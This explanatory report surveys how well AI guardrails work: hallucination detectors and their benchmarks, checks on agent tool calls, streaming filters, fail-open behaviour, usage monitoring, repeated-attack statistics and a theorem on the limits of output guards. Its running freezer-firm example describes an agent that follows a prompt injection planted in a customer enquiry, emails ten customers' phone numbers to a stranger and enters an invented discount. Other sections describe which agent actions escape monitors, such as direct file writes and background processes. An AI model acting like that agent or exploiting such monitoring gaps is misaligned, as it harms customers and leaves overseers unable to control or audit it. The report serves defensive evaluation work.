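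Asking a different model works better than asking the same one again. When one of the models in the study made a self-consistent error, a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error in only 9.6 per cent of cases. But these models answered from memory. Two models given the same outdated price list will probably both quote the outdated price.

### Artificial and natural errors

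Researchers often test detectors on errors they produced on purpose, because finding natural ones takes a lot of human work. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. HaluEval, an older test set, contains wrong answers that a language model was instructed to write. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built a new set, TRIVIA+, from 3,224 answers that three models gave while trying to answer correctly. About 35 per cent of these answers contained something the reference text contradicted or did not support.

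The table gives F1 scores, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), for three of the detectors. The last column covers only TRIVIA+ answers whose reference text was longer than 5,000 characters.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions | TRIVIA+ | TRIVIA+, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 | 0.621 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 | 0.508 |
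| Language model trained on labelled examples | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.504 |

All the detectors scored above 0.8 on the artificial errors and below 0.7 on every set of natural ones. The trained model was almost perfect on HaluEval, probably because it had learned to recognise text that a model writes when told to be wrong. When Chen and colleagues plotted the texts by similarity, HaluEval's bad answers were separate from its good ones, while natural errors were mixed in with correct answers.

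Every detector had a lower F1 on long texts than on texts of under 1,000 characters. The drop ranged from 0.09 to 0.23 and was smallest for the LLM judge. A price list with delivery terms and conditions of sale can easily exceed 5,000 characters.

The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models would probably score higher. Its results on TRIVIA+ imply that it flagged about 29 per cent of the good answers. This is close to the 25 per cent in OpenAI's benchmark, although the two benchmarks used different texts and models.

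SelfCheckGPT scored low on RAGTruth because it flagged almost everything. It caught 92 per cent of the bad answers, but only 21 per cent of the answers it flagged were bad. In Yu and colleagues' test on a relabelled version of RAGTruth, it caught only 17 per cent of the bad answers and raised no false alarms. The two teams used different models, thresholds and numbers of samples, so the name of a method is little help in predicting how a particular installation will behave.

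### Mistakes in the answer key

People also struggle to identify bad answers. After two rounds of training, Chen and colleagues' annotators were correct about 77 per cent of the time individually and 89 per cent of the time when two agreed. The team therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence.

RAGTruth, which many researchers use to train and compare detectors, contains nearly 18,000 answers from six models. Yu and colleagues report that when another group re-examined 408 of them, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Yu's team then reviewed RAGTruth's whole test set and found errors in 676 answers that the original annotators had marked as error-free. For example, one source reported that 100 people on a ship had fallen ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the original annotators missed that the model's summary gave the figures as "100 passengers and 5 crew".

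When a detector correctly flags an error that the labels missed, the test counts the flag as a false alarm, so the detector's measured precision is too low. Some of the 1,549 false alarms in Mulakkayala and colleagues' test may have been real errors. But the new labels are not neutral either, because Yu and colleagues used a language model to choose which answers to review and used the results to test their own detector, which also relies on a language model.

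A detector can score much higher against labels from a similar language model than against human labels. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an LLM judge with a few examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.929 against labels from the same judge without those examples, and 0.692 against human labels. Different judges can also give different results. Mulakkayala and colleagues gave the same 916 rewritten answers to three judge models, which flagged unsupported content in 65, 71 and 98 per cent of them.

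### The best detectors of late 2026

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reported some of the best results on RAGTruth in October 2026. The method runs a language model over the documents, the question and the answer without generating any text. It then averages the vectors that one of the model's middle layers computes for the answer's tokens. A simple classifier converts this average into a probability that the answer contains something unsupported.

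This worked much better than asking the same models for a verdict. Depending on the model, the classifier had an AUC of 0.879 to 0.894, while the verdicts had an AUC of 0.418 to 0.728. The models apparently represented differences that their written answers did not express. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt for the verdicts and did not tune it.

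The method reached an AUC of 0.924 and an F1 of 0.820 when combined with a second detector that marks unsupported words. The published F1 scores of two other systems on the same benchmark are 0.839 and 0.818. The 0.839 dates from 2024, so the best score has not improved in two years. Errors in RAGTruth's labels may be part of the reason, since they would lower even a perfect detector's score.

The overall F1 also overstates performance on answers from better models. About 35 per cent of all test answers were bad, but only about 10 per cent of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were. On answers from these two models, F1 fell to between 0.56 and 0.58 at the default threshold.

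Agents also answer from database records, program code and the output of tools, which look quite different from the prose in most benchmarks. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well detectors could mark the wrong parts of answers about code. An established detector trained on prose had an F1 of 0.17, and the best general-purpose LLM judge tested had 0.22. A small model trained on such material reached 0.60. The errors were artificial, so natural ones may be harder to find.

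Developers of these detectors do not generally present them as proof that an answer is right. The ethical statement in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) advises using the paper's detector to send claims to a human reviewer and warns against using it to certify an answer as true.

### What a stronger judge could fix

Many of these results come from models that are now one or two years old, and there is some evidence that stronger judges could close most of the gap. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), an LLM judge assessed whether answers were faithful to a document and agreed with the majority of five human annotators in all 100 cases. This task was easier than checking an open-ended reply because each case specified the claim to check.

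On other tasks, even recent models still differ from people. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (September 2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with a human annotator on answers about geography. They agreed on 85 per cent of the labels, and Claude was stricter in about two-thirds of the disagreements. With only one annotator, it is hard to tell who was right. Cost is also a constraint. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with human labels but was too expensive to run on all the data.

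A stronger judge may also flag more good answers, at least according to the existing labels. When Yu and colleagues replaced their judge with a more powerful one, recall on their relabelled test set rose from 92.0 to 99.2 per cent, but precision fell from 78.1 to 66.3 per cent.

How much a better judge can help depends on the cause of the error. If the judge has the page with the three-year guarantee and still accepts "two years", it has made an error of judgement. Better models should make fewer of these errors, and ordinary software can avoid some of them by checking that a figure exactly matches its source.

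If the search misses the relevant page, the judge lacks the evidence it needs to check the answer. A better model can partly compensate by searching better. From OpenAI's smallest document store to its largest, the AUC fell by 0.11 with the default model but by 0.03 with gpt-5-mini. The larger gpt-5 did worse than gpt-5-mini at every store size, so a company cannot assume that a more powerful model will check answers better.

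Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested one detector on ten kinds of failure, including hallucination, to separate the effect of the question it was asked from the effect of the information it was given. Questions tailored to each test raised the AUC by only 0.006 on average compared with a generic question. Extra information sometimes helped much more. In a privacy test, a list of the secrets to protect raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.95, but that list practically contained the answers. When the extra information was limited to what a company would realistically have, it helped in only one of seven tests.

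Finally, the evidence may be wrong. Bouke notes that a groundedness check does not flag a sentence that faithfully repeats an incorrect passage. A strong judge might detect a conflict if the documents also included a newer price list. But suppose the freezer firm raised its price this morning and nobody has updated any document. The reply and the documents are the same as yesterday, when the price was right, so a judge that receives only those texts has no basis for a different verdict today.

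## What a check on the final answer never sees

Even a perfect check on the final answer comes too late to stop much of what an agent does. By the time the agent writes its answer, its tools have already run, and the answer may not mention what they did.

### The freezer enquiry, step by step

Suppose the freezer firm lets its agent change customer records and send emails without asking anyone. This isn't unusual. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that customers usually expect Agentforce agents to retrieve data, update records or work with other systems. The security firm Adversa AI, in its profile *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, says the product's most far-reaching default ability is changing customer records and sending email with the user's full permissions.

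An employee asks the agent to deal with the newest enquiry, which contains the planted request for the names and phone numbers of the last ten customers. The agent follows the planted request and also invents a discount.

| Step | What the agent does | Harm already done | What the final answer may mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Fetches the enquiry with the planted line | None yet | The enquiry |
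| 2. Query | Fetches ten customers' names and numbers | The model has received personal data it did not need | Nothing |
| 3. Write | Enters a 15 per cent discount in the stranger's record | The database contains a false entry | "Record updated" |
| 4. Email | Sends the stranger a quote and the ten phone numbers | The data has left the firm | "Reply sent" |
| 5. Answer | Reports to the employee | None | |

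The final answer could be "I have replied to the enquiry and updated the customer's record." This is polite, true and supported by what the tools returned, so checks for toxicity and hallucinations would be right to pass it. It also repeats nothing from the injected instruction. A stronger detector would not help, because nothing is wrong with the text it examines.

The harm came from the email, which the agent wrote as an input to a tool call. If the email had insulted the stranger, a toxicity check on the final answer would have missed that too.

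Blocking the final answer at this stage could make things worse. The employee would see an error message, might assume nothing had happened, and could ask again. The agent might then send a second email.

The firm can correct the record if somebody notices the mistake, but it cannot take back the phone numbers. The false entry can also cause later checks to miss the error. If the stranger writes again next week, the agent may find the discount in the record and repeat it. A groundedness check would pass that reply, because the record now supports the discount.

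### What Microsoft's checks cover

To stop the email, a check has to examine the tool call before it runs. Microsoft offers such checks in Foundry, its platform for building agents. If a check finds a problem, Microsoft does not run the call, and the agent stops until the user writes again. Microsoft estimates that each point where checks run adds a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds. The freezer example would have ten such points, two for each of the four tool calls plus the user's request and the final answer, so the total delay would be half a second to a second.

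In June 2026, Microsoft still provided the preview software for setting up these checks without a service-level agreement, which would be a commitment about its reliability, and did not recommend it for production. The documentation also reveals several gaps:

- **Groundedness.** Microsoft lists this check as unavailable for agents. If a company adds it to a set of checks that a model and an agent share, it takes effect only for the model.
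- **Unsupported tools.** In April 2026, checks on tool traffic worked with eight kinds of tool, including Azure Functions and SharePoint. A company could select the checks for an agent with other tools, but they would do nothing there.
- **Overrides.** An agent's own settings replace those of its model completely. In Microsoft's example, the model has violence checks on input and output, and the agent has its own checks at the same two positions but none on tool traffic. Nothing then scans the tool calls or responses for violence.
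- **Missing settings.** For agents that a company packages itself and runs on Microsoft's servers, the checks are optional. According to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, such an agent runs without any content safety check if the developer leaves out the setting.

Microsoft advertises protection for tool calls and tool responses, "where agents actually take action". A buyer would still have to test whether the protection works for each tool the agent uses.

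Other products run checks at different points. The open-source program agentgateway, which passes messages between agents, models and tools, covers four of the eight points in Microsoft's specification for controlling agents (agentgateway, 2026). These are the points immediately before and after model calls and tool calls. It leaves the user's input and the final output to other software. The add-on described in Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* inspects only input by default, so it checks output only if a company changes the settings.

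Even a check in the right position may lack context. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with permission to post in Slack, a chat service. Posting a meeting summary is fine, but the permission becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Microsoft's specification therefore gives each check a snapshot of the session, which can include earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data. The company's software has to supply that information, because the check has no other memory of the session.

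### Which actions a control can examine

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, measured which of an agent's actions various controls can examine. They identified 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no control. The arrangements differ mainly in whether the control sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the harness (the software that runs the model's tool calls), or in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

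| Position of the control | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over the web | 1 | The content of each request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, local ones included | 3 | The content of each request |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, inputs and session |
| Kernel | 13 | File names, network addresses and processes |

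The control that covers the most paths has the least information about each action. A control in the kernel can detect that a program opened a file, but not which tool call or user request led to it.

Five of the paths avoid every control outside the kernel, so combining several such controls does not help. One is a tool that writes directly to a file, and another is a program that keeps running in the background after the tool call that started it has ended. A further path involves no tool call. The coding assistant Aider reads changes from the model's reply and applies them to files, so a check designed only for tool calls would miss them.

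These numbers come from analysing the designs. Toyoda and colleagues also ran a fixed set of 15 actions under each arrangement while a separate kernel sensor recorded what happened. With both a gateway and the harness's permission system, the controls examined all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections directly.

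ActPlane, the kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues tested, did much worse than the theoretical maximum. It missed eight of the 15 actions, including all seven tool calls, because it monitors only some of the operations that pass through the kernel. Of the other seven actions, it allowed six and blocked one. Based on these results, ActPlane and the other two controls would together have examined 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues did not test the three together.

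The experiment covered only four of the 15 paths and replayed fixed actions without a language model. It measured only whether a control examined an action, not whether the control made the right decision. Ways around a control matter most for agents that can write and run programs. A customer-service agent restricted to a few fixed tools has far fewer of them, and a gateway that carries all its tool calls would at least have examined the freezer firm's email.

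### Answers that appear while the model is writing

Even when the harm is in the final answer, the check may come too late. Applications often stream the answer, displaying it as the model produces it. To check a streamed answer, a company has to delay the text, judge it in fragments or withdraw words that the user may already have read.

Checking the whole answer before releasing it gives the detector the most information, but users may not be willing to wait. OpenAI's hallucination check takes about 7 seconds with the default model. With gpt-5, the median was about 34 seconds, and one check in twenty took almost nine minutes or longer.

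Most providers therefore offer checks on fragments. By default, Amazon's cloud division AWS scans one or more fragments before releasing them, according to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. Kong notes that small fragments allow faster rejection but require more calls to the checking service.

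Splitting a reply into fragments can separate words that belong together. If software cut the freezer reply from the previous section every 50 characters, the first fragment would end with "less a 15 per cent" and "discount" would be in the second. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes a sliding window as an alternative to fixed fragments, and NVIDIA keeps earlier context so that its checks can find violations spread over several fragments. But if the last sentence of a reply contradicts the first, the user has probably read the first before the check can detect the contradiction.

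The fastest option is to send everything immediately and check it in the background. In this mode, AWS blocks the rest of the answer once it finds a problem but cannot mask personal data. According to *Content streaming*, Microsoft's background filter reports a violation within about 1,000 characters, and the application is responsible for removing what it has already displayed. The freezer reply is 112 characters long, so the customer could read all of it before the warning arrived. Ten names and phone numbers would fit into 1,000 characters.

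In 2023, Microsoft allowed only approved customers to use background filtering, because they might receive harmful text before the filter flagged it. By April 2026, the option was open to all customers. Microsoft now recommends it for uses such as internal development tools, and recommends the slower default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

By the time a check removes text from the screen, a reader may have read it and software may have acted on it. A critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2026-42824, let part of an answer take effect before clean-up had run, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the flaw as fully fixed.

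### When the check itself fails

Sometimes a check produces no verdict, for example because a server is down or the judging model returns something the software cannot read. The system then either releases the content anyway, which is called failing open, or blocks it, which is called failing closed.

When the judging model's reply is malformed, OpenAI's hallucination check returns "not flagged" with a confidence of 0 and an error message. An application that reads only the flag would treat the answer as checked and clean. If the document store is missing, the check instead raises an error that the developer can hardly overlook.

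Microsoft's filter for ordinary models also fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response carries the usual success code, and only an error entry in the filter results shows that it was not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for that entry.

Akka, which sells software for running agents, makes its required checks fail closed. It argues that a fail-open check would stop working under heavy load, when it matters most. Microsoft's specification for controlling agents also includes fail-closed handling.

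Failing open seems better on a simple calculation. Suppose a check catches 95 per cent of bad actions but fails to produce a verdict once in 1,000 times. If these failures are random, failing open raises the share of missed actions only from 5 to about 5.1 per cent. If the checks at all ten positions in the freezer example are set to fail closed instead, about 1 task in 100 will stop needlessly.

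But failures are rarely random. During an hour-long outage, a system that fails open releases every output unchecked. Unusual text may also be more likely to confuse a judging model, and some of that text will be what the check was supposed to catch. The average failure rate can therefore make failing open look safer than it is.

Failing closed can stop an agent halfway through a task. The freezer agent could enter a new delivery date in the database and then be unable to email it to the customer. But a company could choose differently for each action, failing closed before an email or a payment and failing open before a search of the public price list. If the check on a draft reply fails, an employee could read the draft instead.

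### Monitoring what agents do

Salesforce also looks for misuse in records of what agents have done. Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, describe a system that reduces about 1.8 million daily prompts to fewer than 30 alerts without reading the prompts. It covers about 55,000 customer organisations and more than 12,000 agents active each day.

The system learns what is normal for each user, agent and organisation, and measures how far a session departs from it. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* lists the signals that worked best, such as the number of database calls, the share of the data an agent accessed, and whether it opened fields it rarely uses. The team also tried to measure the complexity of each database query, but abandoned this because the agents write the queries, so a complicated query is little evidence of anyone's intentions. A language model then explains each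 alert in plain English for the investigator.

Comparing a session with the agent's past behaviour can reveal harm that leaves no trace in the final answer. If the freezer agent normally opens one customer record per enquiry, a session in which it opens ten might stand out. Salesforce points out that the method works best when behaviour is consistent and predictable. A new agent has no history to compare with, and Rittinghouse and Huang told security teams to expect many false alarms during an agent's first 14 days.

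The system described in March 2026 took 12 to 24 hours to detect a problem, so it could help the firm investigate the leak and prevent another, but it could not stop the email. Salesforce planned to score sessions while they ran and to shut down the most abnormal ones automatically, after testing the system against simulated attacks.

Fewer than 30 alerts from 1.8 million prompts is a manageable number for investigators, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses. The number of alerts depends partly on where the team sets the threshold, and the speakers recommended adjusting the detector to produce a desired volume of alerts. If 5 sessions a day were malicious, the system could catch all of them and still raise about 25 false alarms. If 100 were malicious, it would miss at least 70 even if every alert were correct. The impostor who asks for the laboratory's own record would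 probably trigger no alert, because the agent would open one record and send one email, just as it does for an ordinary customer.

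## What a good test result does and does not promise

Even a very low miss rate in a test is not a guarantee, for the following reasons:

1. A test samples cases from some range, such as a collection of known attacks or last month's customer messages.
2. The result limits how often the detector errs on cases from that range.
3. Real traffic drifts away from the range, and an attacker looks for cases outside it.
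4. The limit therefore does not carry over to the cases the detector will meet in use.

This argument shows only that the test cannot rule out failure, not that the detector will fail. An attacker may not even need an attack outside the tested range. If a detector misses 1 per cent of known attacks, the attacker can use one of those.

### Outside the test range

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a good result depends on where the test texts come from. Fomin trained injection classifiers on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. On new texts from the same sources, a typical classifier had an AUC of 0.997. When each dataset was left out of the training in turn and used for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912. The chance that a harmless text scores higher than an attack therefore rose from 0.3 to almost 9 per cent. The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets.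 Some datasets contained only attacks and others only harmless texts, so any feature that identified one of these datasets also identified the correct label.

Rules have the same weakness. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested 174 rules that check an agent's tool calls. With no attacker involved, the rules missed 6.1 per cent of the dangerous actions in one collection and 52.9 per cent in another, which covered cloud services and other subjects the rules were not written for.

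The detector can change too. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches of test cases. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call. A company that doesn't record this name may be relying on test results for a model it is no longer using.

Deliberate attacks add to these problems: published detectors with low reported miss rates have failed against attackers who adapt to them, as Fomin notes.

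### What zero failures can show

Suppose a detector catches all 300 attacks in a test. If its true miss rate were 1 per cent, it would still have a 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, chance of a perfect result. The test therefore shows, at the 95 per cent confidence level, only that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, if a test of n independent cases produces no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate at that confidence level is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1 attack in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 attacks without a miss.

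Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5 includes an example of a good test result. With the company's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser. The technology news site The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/129, or 2.3 per cent of scenarios. The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario, but calculating a smaller upper limit from all 1,290 attempts would be misleading, because attempts at the same scenario are not independent. The 2.3 per cent limit applies only to scenarios chosen in the same way as these. The test also measured the model and its safeguards together. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or in 15 when the model answered without first reasoning at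 length.

### Many attempts

A low miss rate protects less well against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1 per cent, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are not independent, because some targets resist everything an attacker tries and others fail quickly. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time in one attempt, 33.6 per cent in ten and 63 per cent in a hundred. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. It overstated the attacker's chances, but a hundred attempts still raised them from about 1 in 20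 to almost 2 in 3.

Newer models are much harder to attack, but the pattern remains. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios. Without additional safeguards, only 0.56 per cent of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. The second figure is more relevant for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

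### The expected loss

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, express the problem as a lower limit on the expected loss each time someone uses the system:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ.

- α is the probability that the user is an attacker.
- σ is the probability that the attacker then obtains a forbidden output that the check lets through.
- λ is the least that such an output costs.

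A successful attack happens with probability α × σ and causes a loss of at least λ, so it adds at least α × σ × λ to the expected loss. Every other outcome has a loss of zero or more, so the expected loss is at least α × σ × λ.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 enquiries to the freezer firm comes from an attacker, 2 per cent of attackers succeed, and a leak costs at least £100,000. The expected loss is then at least 20 pence per enquiry, or £10,000 a year for 50,000 enquiries. If attackers find a better method and 60 per cent of them succeed, the expected loss rises to at least £300,000 a year.

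The detector's average error rate does not appear in the formula. It could stay the same while σ rises from 2 to 60 per cent, because attacks are a very small part of the traffic. Amer and colleagues assume values for the three quantities rather than estimate them, so a company has to find its own. The hardest to find is σ, because it depends on what attackers will try next.

### Retraining and limiting attempts

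Retraining a detector on the attacks that testers find widens the range of attacks it can catch, and Salesforce does this with its injection detector. Adding rules can have a similar effect. In Yang's study, an extra set of rules for cloud services, written without reference to the test cases, reduced the misses in the unfamiliar collection from 46 to 29 out of 87. But all four of the study's LLM judges had already caught those 17 actions, so a company that already used one of these judges would have gained nothing from the extra rules on that collection.

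Fomin also tried standard techniques for adapting a classifier to new data, such as reweighting the training examples, but the classifier still performed worse on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones. Even if these techniques had closed that gap, an attacker could look for an input unlike any the classifier had learned to handle.

Limiting the number of attempts lowers an attacker's chance of success. If a check misses 1 per cent of attacks, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 per cent in ten independent attempts and about 63 per cent in a hundred. Limits work best when the attacker needs an account that the company can suspend. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and that each attempt increases their risk of being detected.

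Limits on attempts are less effective against indirect injection. A stranger can fill in the freezer firm's form under a new name each time, and one text on a public web page can reach every agent that reads it. Attackers can also practise on other models and then choose which attempts to make within the limit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research showing that inputs designed to fool one model can fool others with a similar structure. In Anthropic's programming test, the attacker had trained on earlier models before it succeeded against Opus 5.

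### Combining different detectors

If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, they jointly miss 1 per cent. If they miss exactly the same attacks, they jointly miss 10 per cent, and the second detector adds nothing. For two detectors with the same miss rate p, the general formula is

joint miss rate = p² + φ × p × (1 − p),

where φ is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they coincide. At a correlation of 0.43, two detectors that each miss 10 per cent would jointly miss 4.9 per cent.

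Yang measured how often different checks missed the same calls in a set of 560 dangerous tool calls. Two of the LLM judges each missed 10.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 6 of the same calls, but they both missed 29, or 5.2 per cent. Combining one of these judges with the rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent, but the combination missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected from independent errors.

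The rules and the judges work differently, which probably explains why their misses overlapped so little. Yang detected no correlation between the misses, but this does not show that they are independent. On unfamiliar subjects, the rules missed about half of the dangerous calls, so they could catch only about half of what a judge missed. An attacker who knows the rules can write a call that none of them matches, leaving only the judge as protection.

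Adding more language models brings surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is also the basic question in a groundedness check. With an average correlation of 0.391 between the judges' errors, the number of independent votes they were worth was

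9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

This number cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many such judges a company adds. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time. People disagree about many of the items, so the judges would probably do better on clearer cases.

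Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while the rate predicted from pairwise correlations was 2.3 per cent.

Engineers have wrongly assumed before that separate systems fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers working separately wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the difficult parts.

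Anthropic says the two layers of its strongest safeguards fail independently because one examines incoming data and the other examines outgoing tool calls. Their different positions are a good reason to expect fewer shared failures, but the published browser results only compare using both layers with using neither, so they cannot show whether the layers' errors are independent. How much a layer adds also depends on the model it is combined with. In the programming test, the layer that examines incoming data reduced successful attempts by two-thirds for Opus 5 but by less than a tenth for Claude Mythos 5.

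Combining detectors can also block more harmless outputs. If the system blocks every output that any detector flags, two detectors that each wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless outputs could together block up to 4 per cent. Together they miss fewer harmful outputs, but the company has measured that lower miss rate on a range of cases too, and an attacker can look for whatever both detectors miss.

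### A stronger judge

A newer model does not always miss fewer dangerous calls. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous calls, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. The older model also wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless calls, compared with 4 for the newer one. A company that replaced the old judge with the new one would get far fewer complaints but let through more than four times as many dangerous calls. Ray compared 23 judges and found no consistent improvement with size.

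*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were substantially more correlated when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. If a company upgrades both its agent and its judge to the best model from one supplier, each will probably make fewer errors, but the judge may be less likely to detect the agent's remaining errors.

A stronger judge can make attacks harder and more expensive, which lowers σ in the formula for the expected loss. However, its miss rate is still measured on a particular range of cases. The NCSC's argument also implies that a judge that reads the attacker's text can itself be a target.

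### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a detector's threshold using a method backed by a mathematical proof. In a simple version, the company collects n examples of violations and ranks them by the detector's score. It multiplies the miss rate it will accept by n + 1 and rounds down to a whole number k. The kth-lowest score becomes the threshold, and the system blocks everything that scores at least that high.

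With 99 examples and a target of 5 per cent, k is 5. If a new violation resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 5 in 100. This holds even for a poor detector, but its threshold will be so low that it also blocks most harmless outputs.

Ray tested the method on the judges using 35 attacker goals. At a target of 5 per cent, every judge had to block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, because Ray set each threshold with about half of the goals, and k rounds down to 0 when there are fewer than 19 examples. At a target of 10 per cent, a judge based on Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of harmless requests.

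An agent that makes many tool calls requires more examples of violations. To keep the risk for a task of 20 calls below 5 per cent, one version of the method divides this target by 20. The resulting limit of 0.25 per cent per call requires at least 399 examples. A company can avoid this division by using complete tasks as examples, but these take more work to collect.

The proof makes the limit on errors within the test range exact if future violations resemble the examples. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that the order in which old and new cases arrive doesn't affect their probabilities. An attacker who chooses a text because it gets a low score violates this assumption. When Ray altered the text shown to the judges in one fixed way, without changing the violations, the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

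Ray also proves a version that allows for attackers. For every step of the task, it adds to the target the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker could cause. That maximum is hard to find, because testing attacks shows only that it is at least as large as the worst increase found so far.

### Accidents and attacks

Average error rates are much more useful for accidental toxicity and hallucinations than for deliberate attacks. Nobody designs accidental errors to evade the detector, so next week's will probably resemble last week's. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 replies a day, 1 per cent contain a hallucination, and the check catches 80 per cent of those. About 20 wrong replies will reach customers each day. The firm can estimate what they cost and decide whether a better check is worth the money.

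The firm can also test the estimate on real traffic. If staff review 300 randomly chosen replies that passed the check and find no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate among released replies below about 1 per cent for that period. Traffic changes over time, so the firm has to repeat the review, especially after changing the model or the documents.

The same review would reveal little about injection. If 1 reply in 10,000 results from an attack, a sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including one. The average can also change suddenly, because an attacker who finds a text that gets past a detector can usually reuse it. The miss rate for that attack is then close to 100 per cent, even if the average over all known attacks is 1 per cent. An attacker can also choose the most valuable target, whereas accidental errors affect cheap and expensive orders alike.

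Amer and colleagues recommend that requirements for such checks specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of attacker. A company can leave out the attacker when errors are accidental, but whether it can do so depends more on the cause of an error than on its type. A user may deliberately provoke an abusive reply to embarrass the company, or someone may plant a false document for the agent to quote. In such cases, average error rates are as unreliable as they are for injection.

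Accidental errors can also be numerous, for example when an outdated price list causes the same mistake in every quote. But once the firm corrects the list, nobody will look for another way to get the old price past the check.

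## What has been proved impossible, and what has not

No test can show that a detector is perfect, but a perfect detector might still exist. Whether it can is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on what the detector has to recognise. In November 2026, Amer and colleagues proved where the boundary lies for checks on a model's output. They call any such check a guard, whether it is a word list or a language model. A guard is an algorithm that receives a prompt and an output and always returns either "block" or "pass". The theorem needs five more terms:

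- policy: the set of all forbidden outputs, with every other output permitted
- sound: the guard blocks every forbidden output
- permissive: the guard passes every permitted output
- exact: the guard is both sound and permissive
- decidable: some algorithm correctly sorts every possible text into forbidden or permitted, and always finishes

A guard can easily be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, but customers want a guard that is both sound and permissive.

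### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a model can produce any finite text. Amer and colleagues' Theorem 1 then has two parts:

(a) An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

(b) If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. A sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive guard passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

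The proof is short:

1. If an algorithm can decide the policy, use it as the guard. It blocks the forbidden outputs and nothing else, so it is exact.
2. Now suppose that an exact guard exists and someone wants to know whether a text is forbidden. The guard also needs a prompt, so run the model on one combination of prompt and random choices after another until it produces the text. This search always ends, because the model can produce any text.
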